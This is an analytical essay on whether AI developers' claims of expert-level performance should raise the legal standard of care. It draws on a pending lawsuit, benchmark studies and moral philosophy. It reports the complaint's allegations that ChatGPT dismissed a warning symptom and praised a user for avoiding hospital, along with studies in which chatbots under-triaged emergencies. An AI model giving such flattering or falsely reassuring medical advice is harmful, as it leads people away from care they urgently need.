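# Should developers' capability claims set the duty of care owed by AI products?

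## The question and the legal terms it needs

A capability claim is a public statement, by an AI developer or on its behalf, about what an AI system can do or how well it does it. Developers make these claims in launch announcements, benchmark reports, interviews and product names, and many recent claims compare the system with a trained professional. The same developers usually ask people, in their terms of use, not to rely on the system as they would on a professional. When someone relies on it anyway and is harmed, a court may have to decide how good the system should have been and how carefully the developer should have built it. Whether the developer's claims should affect that decision is both a legal and an ethical question.

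In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, published on 18 June 2026, OpenAI compared its model GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians. The physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with the model's answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. By OpenAI's account, the model's answers were "rated higher than physician-written and older model responses". The panel also found that the model missed warning signs, or failed to refer people to care, less often than the physicians did. The model is available to every free user of ChatGPT, and OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions.

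In its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, OpenAI tells those same people not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice". As far as the law allows, it also supplies the service "as is", disclaims all warranties, and caps its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is larger, so the cap for a free user is $100. OpenAI's usage policies go further. According to the law firm Baker Donelson in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, they now forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The firm added that the tools would work as before, so a user can still ask for a diagnosis and get one.

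The launch and the terms do not strictly contradict each other. An AI's written answer can be better than a doctor's written answer and still be a poor replacement for a doctor, who can take a pulse and order a scan. But the launch encourages users to rely on the product while the terms discourage it, and courts do not always enforce a disclaimer (a statement that limits what the developer promises or what the user may rely on). Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, said "who knows if this is going to be sufficient" about OpenAI's revised terms.

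### Negligence, step by step

A pending case shows where developers' capability claims might enter the legal analysis. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. His lawyers' pleading, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), contains allegations, not findings, but it goes through the law element by element.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on the model GPT-4o, and came to consult it about most of his health problems. According to the complaint, it diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which his doctors attributed to lack of movement. Hours earlier he had described a tenderness in his groin, and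 ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers an earlier suit, which a college student's family filed in May over advice about mixing drugs, although some coverage presented Winters's suit as the first of its kind.

Negligence is the part of the law that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The person suing has to prove every part of the claim, and normally loses if even one part is not proved.

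The first step is duty, which is whether the defendant owed this person any care at all. Winters's lawyers plead that OpenAI owed all foreseeable users reasonable care in design. The next step is the standard of care, which is how much care or skill the duty requires. By default, the standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and the complaint describes that person as a "reasonably prudent technology company". Many textbooks treat the standard as part of the following step, breach, but separating the two is useful here.

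Breach means conduct that falls below the standard of care. Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to release GPT-4o in May 2024, favoured features that kept people talking over features that protected them, and built no hard stop for conversations about medical care.

The breach must also have caused the harm or, in the wording California courts use, been a "substantial factor" in it. This may be the hardest part of the case. By his own account, Winters had spent years seeing doctors who dismissed his symptoms, and he stayed at home although relatives and people at his church wanted him to get medical help. OpenAI can argue that he might have stayed at home without ChatGPT. The company has already hinted at this argument in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, where it objects to treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's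 medical decisions". His lawyers say that ChatGPT's replies kept him away from help, for example by calling his decision to avoid hospital "incredibly brave". Capability claims can matter here too, because someone who has read that a system outperforms doctors has a reason to follow it over them. The legal term for acting on a claim because one believes it is reliance.

Last, negligence requires damage. Winters pleads medical injury, pain and financial loss. A dangerous answer that nobody follows does not normally support a negligence suit.

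The complaint also pleads strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect (the consumer-expectations test), or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A product can also be defective because it lacked a warning about dangers that the maker knew of or could have known of at the time. The injured person still has to prove the defect, causation and damage. Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have disagreed about whether software is one. Winters's lawyers hedge by describing ChatGPT as a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

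### Duty and standard are different questions

In everyday speech, "a higher duty of care" usually means that someone has to be more careful. Lawyers distinguish the duty from the standard of care. Duty concerns whether the relationship between two people requires one to take care toward the other at all. In American courts a judge decides this, usually for a whole class of cases at once. The standard is how much care the law requires, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met it. A neighbour who offers to treat a rash and a dermatologist who treats the same rash both owe the patient care, but the law expects more skill from the dermatologist.

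Capability claims bear mostly on the standard of care rather than on whether a duty exists. A company that releases a product to the public generally owes its users some care against physical injury, whatever its advertising says, and the complaint asserts this duty in a couple of sentences. The law is less settled where bad advice costs people only money. Courts are slower to find a duty in those cases, and a statement that invites reliance can help create one. For injuries like Winters's, the dispute is over the standard. His lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician, The Next Web reported, and OpenAI replies that "ChatGPT is not a doctor", which makes more sense as an argument about the standard than as a denial of all duty.

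"The standard of a physician" is ambiguous when the adviser is software, because negligence law applies to people and companies, and ChatGPT is neither. A court could treat each answer as advice from OpenAI and compare it with what a competent doctor would have written. Or it could ask what a company that advertises physician-level answers should have done before release, such as testing how often the model recognises an emergency. OpenAI could be liable for one bad reply despite years of careful testing under the first approach, but probably not under the second. Doctors are not liable for every mistake either, since the law requires them to use reasonable skill. The complaint draws on both approaches, measuring OpenAI against a prudent technology company in its ordinary negligence counts and against medical licensing law in a separate one.

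### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Capability claims vary in how specific they are and in who hears them. Advertisements tend to mix vague claims with checkable ones. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 page for business customers, OpenAI promises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional work. That is close to puffery, exaggerated praise that the law assumes no reasonable buyer relies on. OpenAI also reports on the page that, on its own benchmark of risky computer tasks, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

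Product names such as "ChatGPT for Clinicians" and "ChatGPT for Healthcare" suggest who should use the product and for what, even though they contain no figure to check. Users see the name every time they open the product. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI instructs customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information it provides.

Benchmark results are the most precise capability claims, and their weakness is usually the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, and notes that OpenAI built the benchmark itself. OpenAI responds that its models also lead outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM, and that anyone can inspect the benchmark and its data. It also reported that doctors tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work before launch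 and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

Executives speak more loosely. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but left users to decide whether the new model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so taken literally the remark is a very large capability claim. But it would be hard to sue on, because he offered it to reporters as a personal belief. Altman called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, which is more a claim about how well it behaves than about what it can do.

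Sales documents reach fewer people, but those people are deciding whether to buy. Some claims in these documents come from customers. OpenAI quotes an executive at the software company Box, who found Astra more than 10% less likely to make "confidently incorrect assertions". Because OpenAI chose the quotation and published it to sell its product, it counts as a claim made on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from 16 November 2026, offers healthcare organisations "stronger clinical answers" and links to its sales team.

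The system's own output can also contain a capability claim. A chatbot can generate the sentence "I am a doctor", which is an express claim, or it can imply expertise by its manner. Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT implied expertise by assessing his condition with a clinician's confidence and by drawing on his earlier messages as a doctor would on a patient's file. An implied claim is harder to prove than a printed one. But a user is sure to see the output and the product's name, and may never see a benchmark report or an interview.

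### What a claim can do in a legal dispute

The law has several uses for a capability claim, and one sentence can serve more than one of them.

1. A false claim can be a wrong in itself, as a misrepresentation or as unlawful advertising; Winters's lawyers plead that OpenAI promoted safety features while knowing that they routinely failed.
2. A definite claim can become a term of the sale, called an express warranty, so that the buyer can sue because the product does not match it.
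3. A claim to professional skill can fix the level of skill that the law then demands, on the principle known as holding out.
4. A claim can raise the safety that ordinary buyers expect, and with it the line below which a product counts as defective.
5. A claim can bring a product under a regulator's rules, as when a maker's promotion shows that the intended use of its software is to diagnose disease.
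6. A claim can be evidence of what the maker knew, which is how the complaint uses OpenAI's figure of 230 million people a week.

The complaint somewhat overstates what that last figure covers. It says 230 million people seek "medical advice", but OpenAI wrote of health and wellness questions, which include questions about insurance paperwork as well as chest pain. Even so, the number makes it hard for OpenAI to say it did not foresee medical use.

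The most important distinction in the list is between holding a developer liable for a false or misleading claim and using the claim to set the standard of care. Suppose a free user reads the June 2026 announcement, then asks ChatGPT about a swollen calf after a long flight. The reply recommends rest, but the swelling is caused by a clot, which reaches the lungs. If the user sues over the claim itself, they must show that the announcement was false or misleading. That suit would probably fail, because OpenAI can produce its 3,500 reviewed responses, and one bad reply does not refute a statement about how a panel rated the answers overall. If the claim sets the standard of care, a court would ask what a competent physician would have written in reply to the same question. If the physician would have sent the user for a scan that day, the reply fell below the standard, and OpenAI could not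 defend itself by showing that the announcement was true.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the comparison with physicians was rigged, but the user got sound advice and recovered. A regulator could still penalise the false advertising. The user would have no injury to sue for, so no court would need to decide what standard of care applied.

Winters fits neither version neatly. He used GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025, so he cannot have relied on a June 2026 announcement about a different model. His lawyers cite an OpenAI statement from August 2024 that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information", which is much weaker than a claim to match doctors. Most of the marketing they complain about concerns built-in safeguards, so they have a better argument about how safe buyers expected ChatGPT to be than about how much medical skill OpenAI had professed. People who used ChatGPT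 after June 2026 could point to a direct comparison with physicians and to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), in which OpenAI invited Americans to connect their medical records. OpenAI published it on 23 July, two days after the date on Winters's complaint.

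## What a claim of expert-level performance asserts, and how users act on it

A developer who says that a system performs like an expert may mean any of several things. The system may have done well on an exam that experts take. It may have found the right answer more often than experts did on a fixed set of cases. People may have made better decisions with it than they would have made alone. Or it may give sound answers nearly every time, even to badly worded questions. Developers mostly publish evidence about exams and fixed cases, which are the easiest to test. A duty of care mostly concerns users' decisions and the system's reliability, because people get hurt when they misunderstand an answer or receive a bad one.

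### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of that percentile. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written work. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report did not explain how it had calculated this one. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in which the researchers who ran the simulation reported using a chart from "a recent exam administration".

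A score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on the chart for Illinois's February 2019 exam, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with July candidates, using Illinois's July chart, and with first-time candidates. For the first-time group, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve, doubled the published multiple-choice average of 143.8 to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam, and calculated the spread from the pass mark and the share of candidates who fell below it. On that curve, GPT-4 beat about 62% of first-time candidates.

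The comparison with qualified lawyers takes one more step. About 31 in every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69 who pass, and GPT-4 beat 31 of them, or about 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which matches the figure in his tables for a score of 300.)

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
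| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. He had more doubts about the written half, because the graders were lawyers with no reported training in marking bar exams, had no official marking guide, and at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

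Another of Martínez's experiments matters more for ordinary users. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when he just asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% when he added worked examples and carefully formatted instructions. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on multiple choice. A developer could truthfully advertise the higher figure while most customers, who type plain questions, got the lower one.

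The dispute is out of date as a guide to what AI can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins from models that have helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But the insurer Nippon Life cites the score in a pending suit against OpenAI, and the score also shows how ambiguous such claims can be. "Top 10% of test takers" was roughly true of one unusual group, so whether it misled anyone depends on which group readers had in mind. Even from an accurate percentile, readers could infer little about the care a client should get. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general law and not the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not what practising lawyers do.

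### Beating doctors on set cases

Microsoft's tests of AI diagnosis are closer to professional work than an exam is. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed "up to 85%" of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. MAI-DxO coordinates existing language models, and the headline result used OpenAI's o3.

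In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's researchers turned 304 published cases into step-by-step encounters. The AI or the doctor decided which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model had the case file and released only the information they asked for. This is a much better test than multiple choice, because knowing what to ask is a large part of diagnosis.

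The comparison group was the weak point. The 21 British and American doctors got 19.9% of the cases right, but they were all generalists and worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. In practice, a family doctor with one of these puzzling cases would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist.

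*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, that addressed part of that criticism. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, but this time the physicians had reference materials. On very hard cases from the same journal as before, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

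The AI still easily outperformed the physicians in this fairer comparison, where they had reference materials. But its advantage fell from more than four times to 2.3 times on the hard cases and 1.7 times on the typical ones, while its own accuracy barely changed. The reference materials may not explain the whole drop, since the two studies may have differed in other ways. A court that used "better than physicians" as its standard would have to ask which physicians the AI was compared with and what reference materials they had.

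Another *Science* study, from April 2026, tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers from the hospital and Harvard Medical School graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. This is good evidence of diagnostic skill, but weaker evidence of how a chatbot would perform for a person alone at home, because hospital staff had already examined these patients and recorded their findings.

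### The same models in ordinary hands

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested that situation directly. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

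Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

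In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of cases when talking with a participant, compared with 94.7% on its own. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. Participants also often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. In the worst example, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

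Developers share the blame when users leave out details. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and part of a doctor's job is to draw the details out. If a company tells the public that its product matches physicians, a reasonable listener could assume that it does this too. Bean and colleagues also found that the usual tests would not have revealed the problem to a developer. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Testing with simulated patients instead of people did not help much, because the simulated patients did better than the human participants and succeeded on different scenarios.

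The study is especially relevant to Scott Winters's suit because GPT-4o is the model he began with and one of the ten scenarios was a pulmonary embolism. It is weaker evidence about current products. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, although they doubt that real users will necessarily benefit. Their participants were also imagining an illness from a written description, without the pain or the fear. OpenAI's June 2026 comparison does not settle whether newer models help real users, because its physicians judged the quality of written answers, not what patients then did.

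### How often a good system gives a bad answer

An average can hide a cluster of dangerous failures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clusters in the consumer product that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The study ran 60 patient descriptions in 16 variations each, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Each of the 960 responses recommended one of four levels of urgency. On cases with a single correct answer, the product was right 93% of the time when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within a day or two. In emergencies, it recommended the emergency department only 48% of the time.

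The 64 emergency responses came from just two clinical situations, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so a news report that "ChatGPT misses half of emergencies" would be wrong. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The product got all 128 responses right in tests of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were still fairly stable but getting worse. In one asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor breathing, then treated the attack as less than an emergency.

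Irrelevant details could also change the outcome. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 variations of the case, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' study predates OpenAI's June 2026 claims about GPT-5.5 Instant. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates a later generation of models on questions about breathing and the lungs. In the high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two studies' scenarios differ too much to show how far the technology had improved, but ChatGPT-5.5's 8% failure rate is still high enough to matter for patients with serious conditions such as a clot in the lung.

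Sellers of legal research software have made claims about reliability. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to that product and two from Thomson Reuters for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 33%, although all three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database. The LexisNexis claim might have been true if read narrowly, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it. But a busy lawyer would probably have read it as a promise that the answers were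 safe to use.

Kelly and colleagues at Google have the clearest measure of the difference between peak and dependable performance. Their benchmark has 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models, then calculated how often each model gets a single try right and how often it would get all four variants of a question right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

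| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 tries right, because small error rates compound. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Astra does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. The difference between repeatable and random errors could matter in a lawsuit, because a developer can find a repeatable failure by testing and warn people about it, whereas a random one may show up only after many runs of the same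 question.

These figures don't directly measure performance in medicine or law. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The human volunteers got 90.8% of the basic questions right on a single try, scoring below the best models, and the researchers never tested whether the volunteers were consistent.

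Still, a user's risk grows with repeated use. If someone asks a chatbot 50 health questions over a year, and each answer independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 36%. Most of the bad answers would do no harm, and a doctor answering 50 questions would also make mistakes. But a developer that advertises only its product's average single-try performance has not told users how often the product fails when failure is dangerous, and may not know.

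### Whether claims change what people do

Developers' claims matter more because they influence how people use the products. The best experiment on this is a study of drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020). It trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac, which could steer and control its own speed on certain highways as long as the driver kept watching the road. The researchers hid the car's logos. They told half the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. They told the other half that it was called "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials gave the same basic safety information.

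When asked about their role, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to pay attention at all times. Yet in each of the eight situations the researchers described, including some the car could not handle, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system. While driving, they kept both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. The gap was wider at the start of the drive, at 81% compared with 61%.

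This result is awkward for AI developers, who rely on terms of use that tell people to check the output and consult a professional. A user may read and understand that instruction and still rely on the product more because of everything else the company has said. The drivers in the AutonoDrive group knew the rule but had formed a higher opinion of the machine.

The experiment changed the name and the emphasis of the materials together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. The system allowed hands-free driving, so taking both hands off the wheel was not misuse. A researcher also sat in the passenger seat throughout the drive of about 35 minutes, so the study cannot show whether the description would lead to more crashes. Singer and Jenness cite a German driving-simulator experiment that came closer to showing this. Drivers who had read a trust-building introduction to a more highly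 automated car looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects an exaggerated description. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator study in which drivers given an overstated account of adaptive cruise control trusted it less and less over three drives. In their own experiment, some differences between the groups shrank after the drive, but often because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident too. After the drive, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles alongside, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. People learn little from an uneventful drive about hazards they did not meet. The same is probably true of a run of medical answers that seem good, and a patient may take months to learn that one was wrong.

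A product's name alone can affect what people think it can do. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone about five driving systems that all required constant attention. Each driver heard two of the system names, without the makers' names. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

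Teoh (2020) acknowledges in *What's in a name?* that the survey measured opinions and that few respondents had ever driven a car with such a system. Some may also have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about the company. IIHS later surveyed owners of cars with these systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were the most likely to think that a risky activity became safe once the system was on, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist the least likely. Cadillac's television advertisements had shown drivers clapping along to a song, and IIHS thinks that design and marketing "likely contributed" to the difference. But the owners also differed in other ways, such as the proportion who were men, and people who want to drive hands-free may choose a car that lets them.

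The evidence on AI advice is thinner. Bean and colleagues did not tell participants which model they were using or how well it was supposed to perform, so their study cannot show how a capability claim affects users. It does hint at the effect of implied claims, because one participant, when asked to justify a choice, explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide, since Kelly and colleagues found that only 7% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's models included doubt or alternatives, against 39% for Anthropic's. A proper test would give two groups the same chatbot and disclaimer, tell only one group that the chatbot had outperformed physicians, and compare how many people in each followed a bad answer. Until someone reports that result, a lawyer who argues that a benchmark announcement changed a client's behavior will have to prove it from the client's own history,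 including whether the client ever saw the announcement.

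## The moral argument from inviting reliance to owing more care

Suppose a lawyer proves that a client followed a chatbot's advice because its developer had compared it with physicians. The lawyer still has to explain why that comparison should change what the developer owed the client. The most natural explanation is a moral argument in four steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. A developer that claims expertise for a system invites people to rely on it in place of something else, such as a visit to a doctor.
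2. Whoever invites reliance for gain must take care that it is warranted.
3. What the developer claimed fixes how much care that is.
4. So a developer that presents its system as an expert must meet an expert's standard.

Even if the argument is sound, courts may have practical reasons not to enforce the duty it supports, such as the difficulty of finding out who saw which advertisement. If the argument fails, developers may still owe their users a great deal for reasons unrelated to their claims.

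### When a claim invites reliance

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) argues in *The Realm of Rights* that a speaker gives her word when she asserts something and invites a listener to rely on it, and the listener accepts the invitation, which Thomson calls uptake. The listener then has a claim against the speaker that the statement be true. Many assertions don't invite reliance. In Thomson's example, two people are walking through a park when one idly wonders how often the gardeners mow the lawns, and the other answers, just as idly, "Once a week". Both know that nothing depends on the answer, so the speaker has not given her word. Promising is only one way to give one's word. A manager who assures a customer that an employee will deliver on Friday has given his word about what someone else will do, so a developer can presumably give its word about what its software will do.

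A benchmark paper for other engineers may be closer to the remark in the park. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement is unlike that remark because it compared ChatGPT's answers with those of the professionals users might otherwise have asked. An advertisement for a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment also invites reliance, but gives them no reason to skip the appointment.

A developer can object that its terms of use withdraw the invitation. Someone who says "I plan to come, but I may change my mind" has indeed given fair warning. But such a warning works by changing what the listener expects, and a sentence in terms that few people read does little to change that. Even drivers who could state the rule about paying attention relied more on a car after reading materials that praised it. The developer's best reply is that adults should read what they agree to, and that no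 company can check the expectations of millions of people. That is a good reason not to demand a perfect warning, but it doesn't justify putting the comparison with doctors in the announcement and the warning somewhere else.

People sometimes rely on someone who never invited them to. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by OpenAI, recall the rumour that Immanuel Kant's schedule was so regular that people could set their clocks by it. Someone made late by a change in his routine could be disappointed but could hardly feel betrayed, because Kant didn't know that anyone was counting on him. But when a scheduling app fails, users can reasonably feel betrayed by the company behind it. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction between relying on someone and trusting them. On a later account by Karen Jones, which Clatterbuck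 and colleagues adopt, trustworthy people are competent at the task, treat other people's dependence as a reason to come through, and reliably signal both. A capability claim signals competence, and a developer that publishes one to attract users cannot say, as Kant could, that it didn't know they were relying on it.

### Why inviting reliance creates a duty

The best support for premise 2 is T. M. Scanlon's work on promises, in "Promises and Practices" (1990) and chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A tradition going back to David Hume explains the duty to keep promises by the social practice of promising. Scanlon instead thinks that breaking a promise is one of several ways of wronging people through the expectations one has given them. In one of his examples, two strangers on opposite banks of a river each have the other's weapon. One signals that they should swap, gets his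 spear back and walks off without returning the boomerang. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that he wrongs the other stranger even though he made no promise and the two have no convention between them.

Scanlon proposes four principles, which would ask different things of a developer:

- **Principle M** forbids manipulation. Nobody may get another person to act by raising the expectation of something in return that they have no intention of giving, when they can foresee that the other person will lose significantly. Lee (2010), in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces the full wording. A developer would break it by selling subscriptions with a promise of human review that it never meant to provide.
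- **Principle D** requires due care not to give people reasonable but false expectations that could cost them a lot.
- **Principle L** concerns loss prevention. Anyone who has raised such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, must take reasonable steps to protect the other person from loss, for example by warning them in time or compensating them.
- **Principle F**, the principle of fidelity, requires the speaker to do what the other person expects, unless that person agrees otherwise. Warning or paying is not enough.

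Scanlon defends these principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, describes the test as a comparison of burdens. People have strong reasons to want to plan around what will actually happen, while a speaker can avoid the duty just by qualifying what they say. The comparison seems even more one-sided for medical AI, because due care requires the developer to do some testing or make a more modest announcement, and without it a user can lose their health.

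Scanlon's argument doesn't directly cover most capability claims, because it concerns what a speaker will do and they are usually about what a product can do. But a patient who plans around a falsehood is harmed in the same way in both cases, and Thomson's account covers statements of every kind. In one of her examples, a traveller on her way to the station asks a passer-by whether she has time to catch the 10:30 train. He looks at his watch and says it is ten o'clock. She slows down, and then he notices that the town clock shows 10:23. Thomson thinks he must shout or run after her, unless he has a sprained ankle and she is already a block away.

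The passer-by gains nothing by answering, so a duty can arise without the "for gain" condition in premise 2. Gain affects how much trouble the speaker must go to. A company that makes money from people's reliance, and can message every user the same day, owes more than a shout. Thomson adds that the passer-by would not have to repay a million dollars if the traveller missed a contract signing, and asks why anyone with so much at stake would rely on a stranger for the time. A developer that has advertised its system as the thing to rely on is in a poor position to ask its users that question.

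Developers can fail in this duty through recklessness or negligence, a distinction Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate with cars. A driver who knows the brakes are bad and drives anyway is reckless, while one who has never had them checked is negligent. By the same reasoning, a developer who advertises physician-level advice is reckless if tests with ordinary people have already gone badly, and negligent if it hasn't run such tests.

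Some philosophers object that promises do not get their force from expectations. Joseph Raz and David Owens hold different versions of the view that a person who makes a promise uses a power to bind themselves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Promises*, 2008). A developer could argue that it never used that power, and cite its terms of use as proof. That would be a good defence against a charge of breaking a promise, but premise 2 is about carelessness, and the passer-by never chose to bind himself either.

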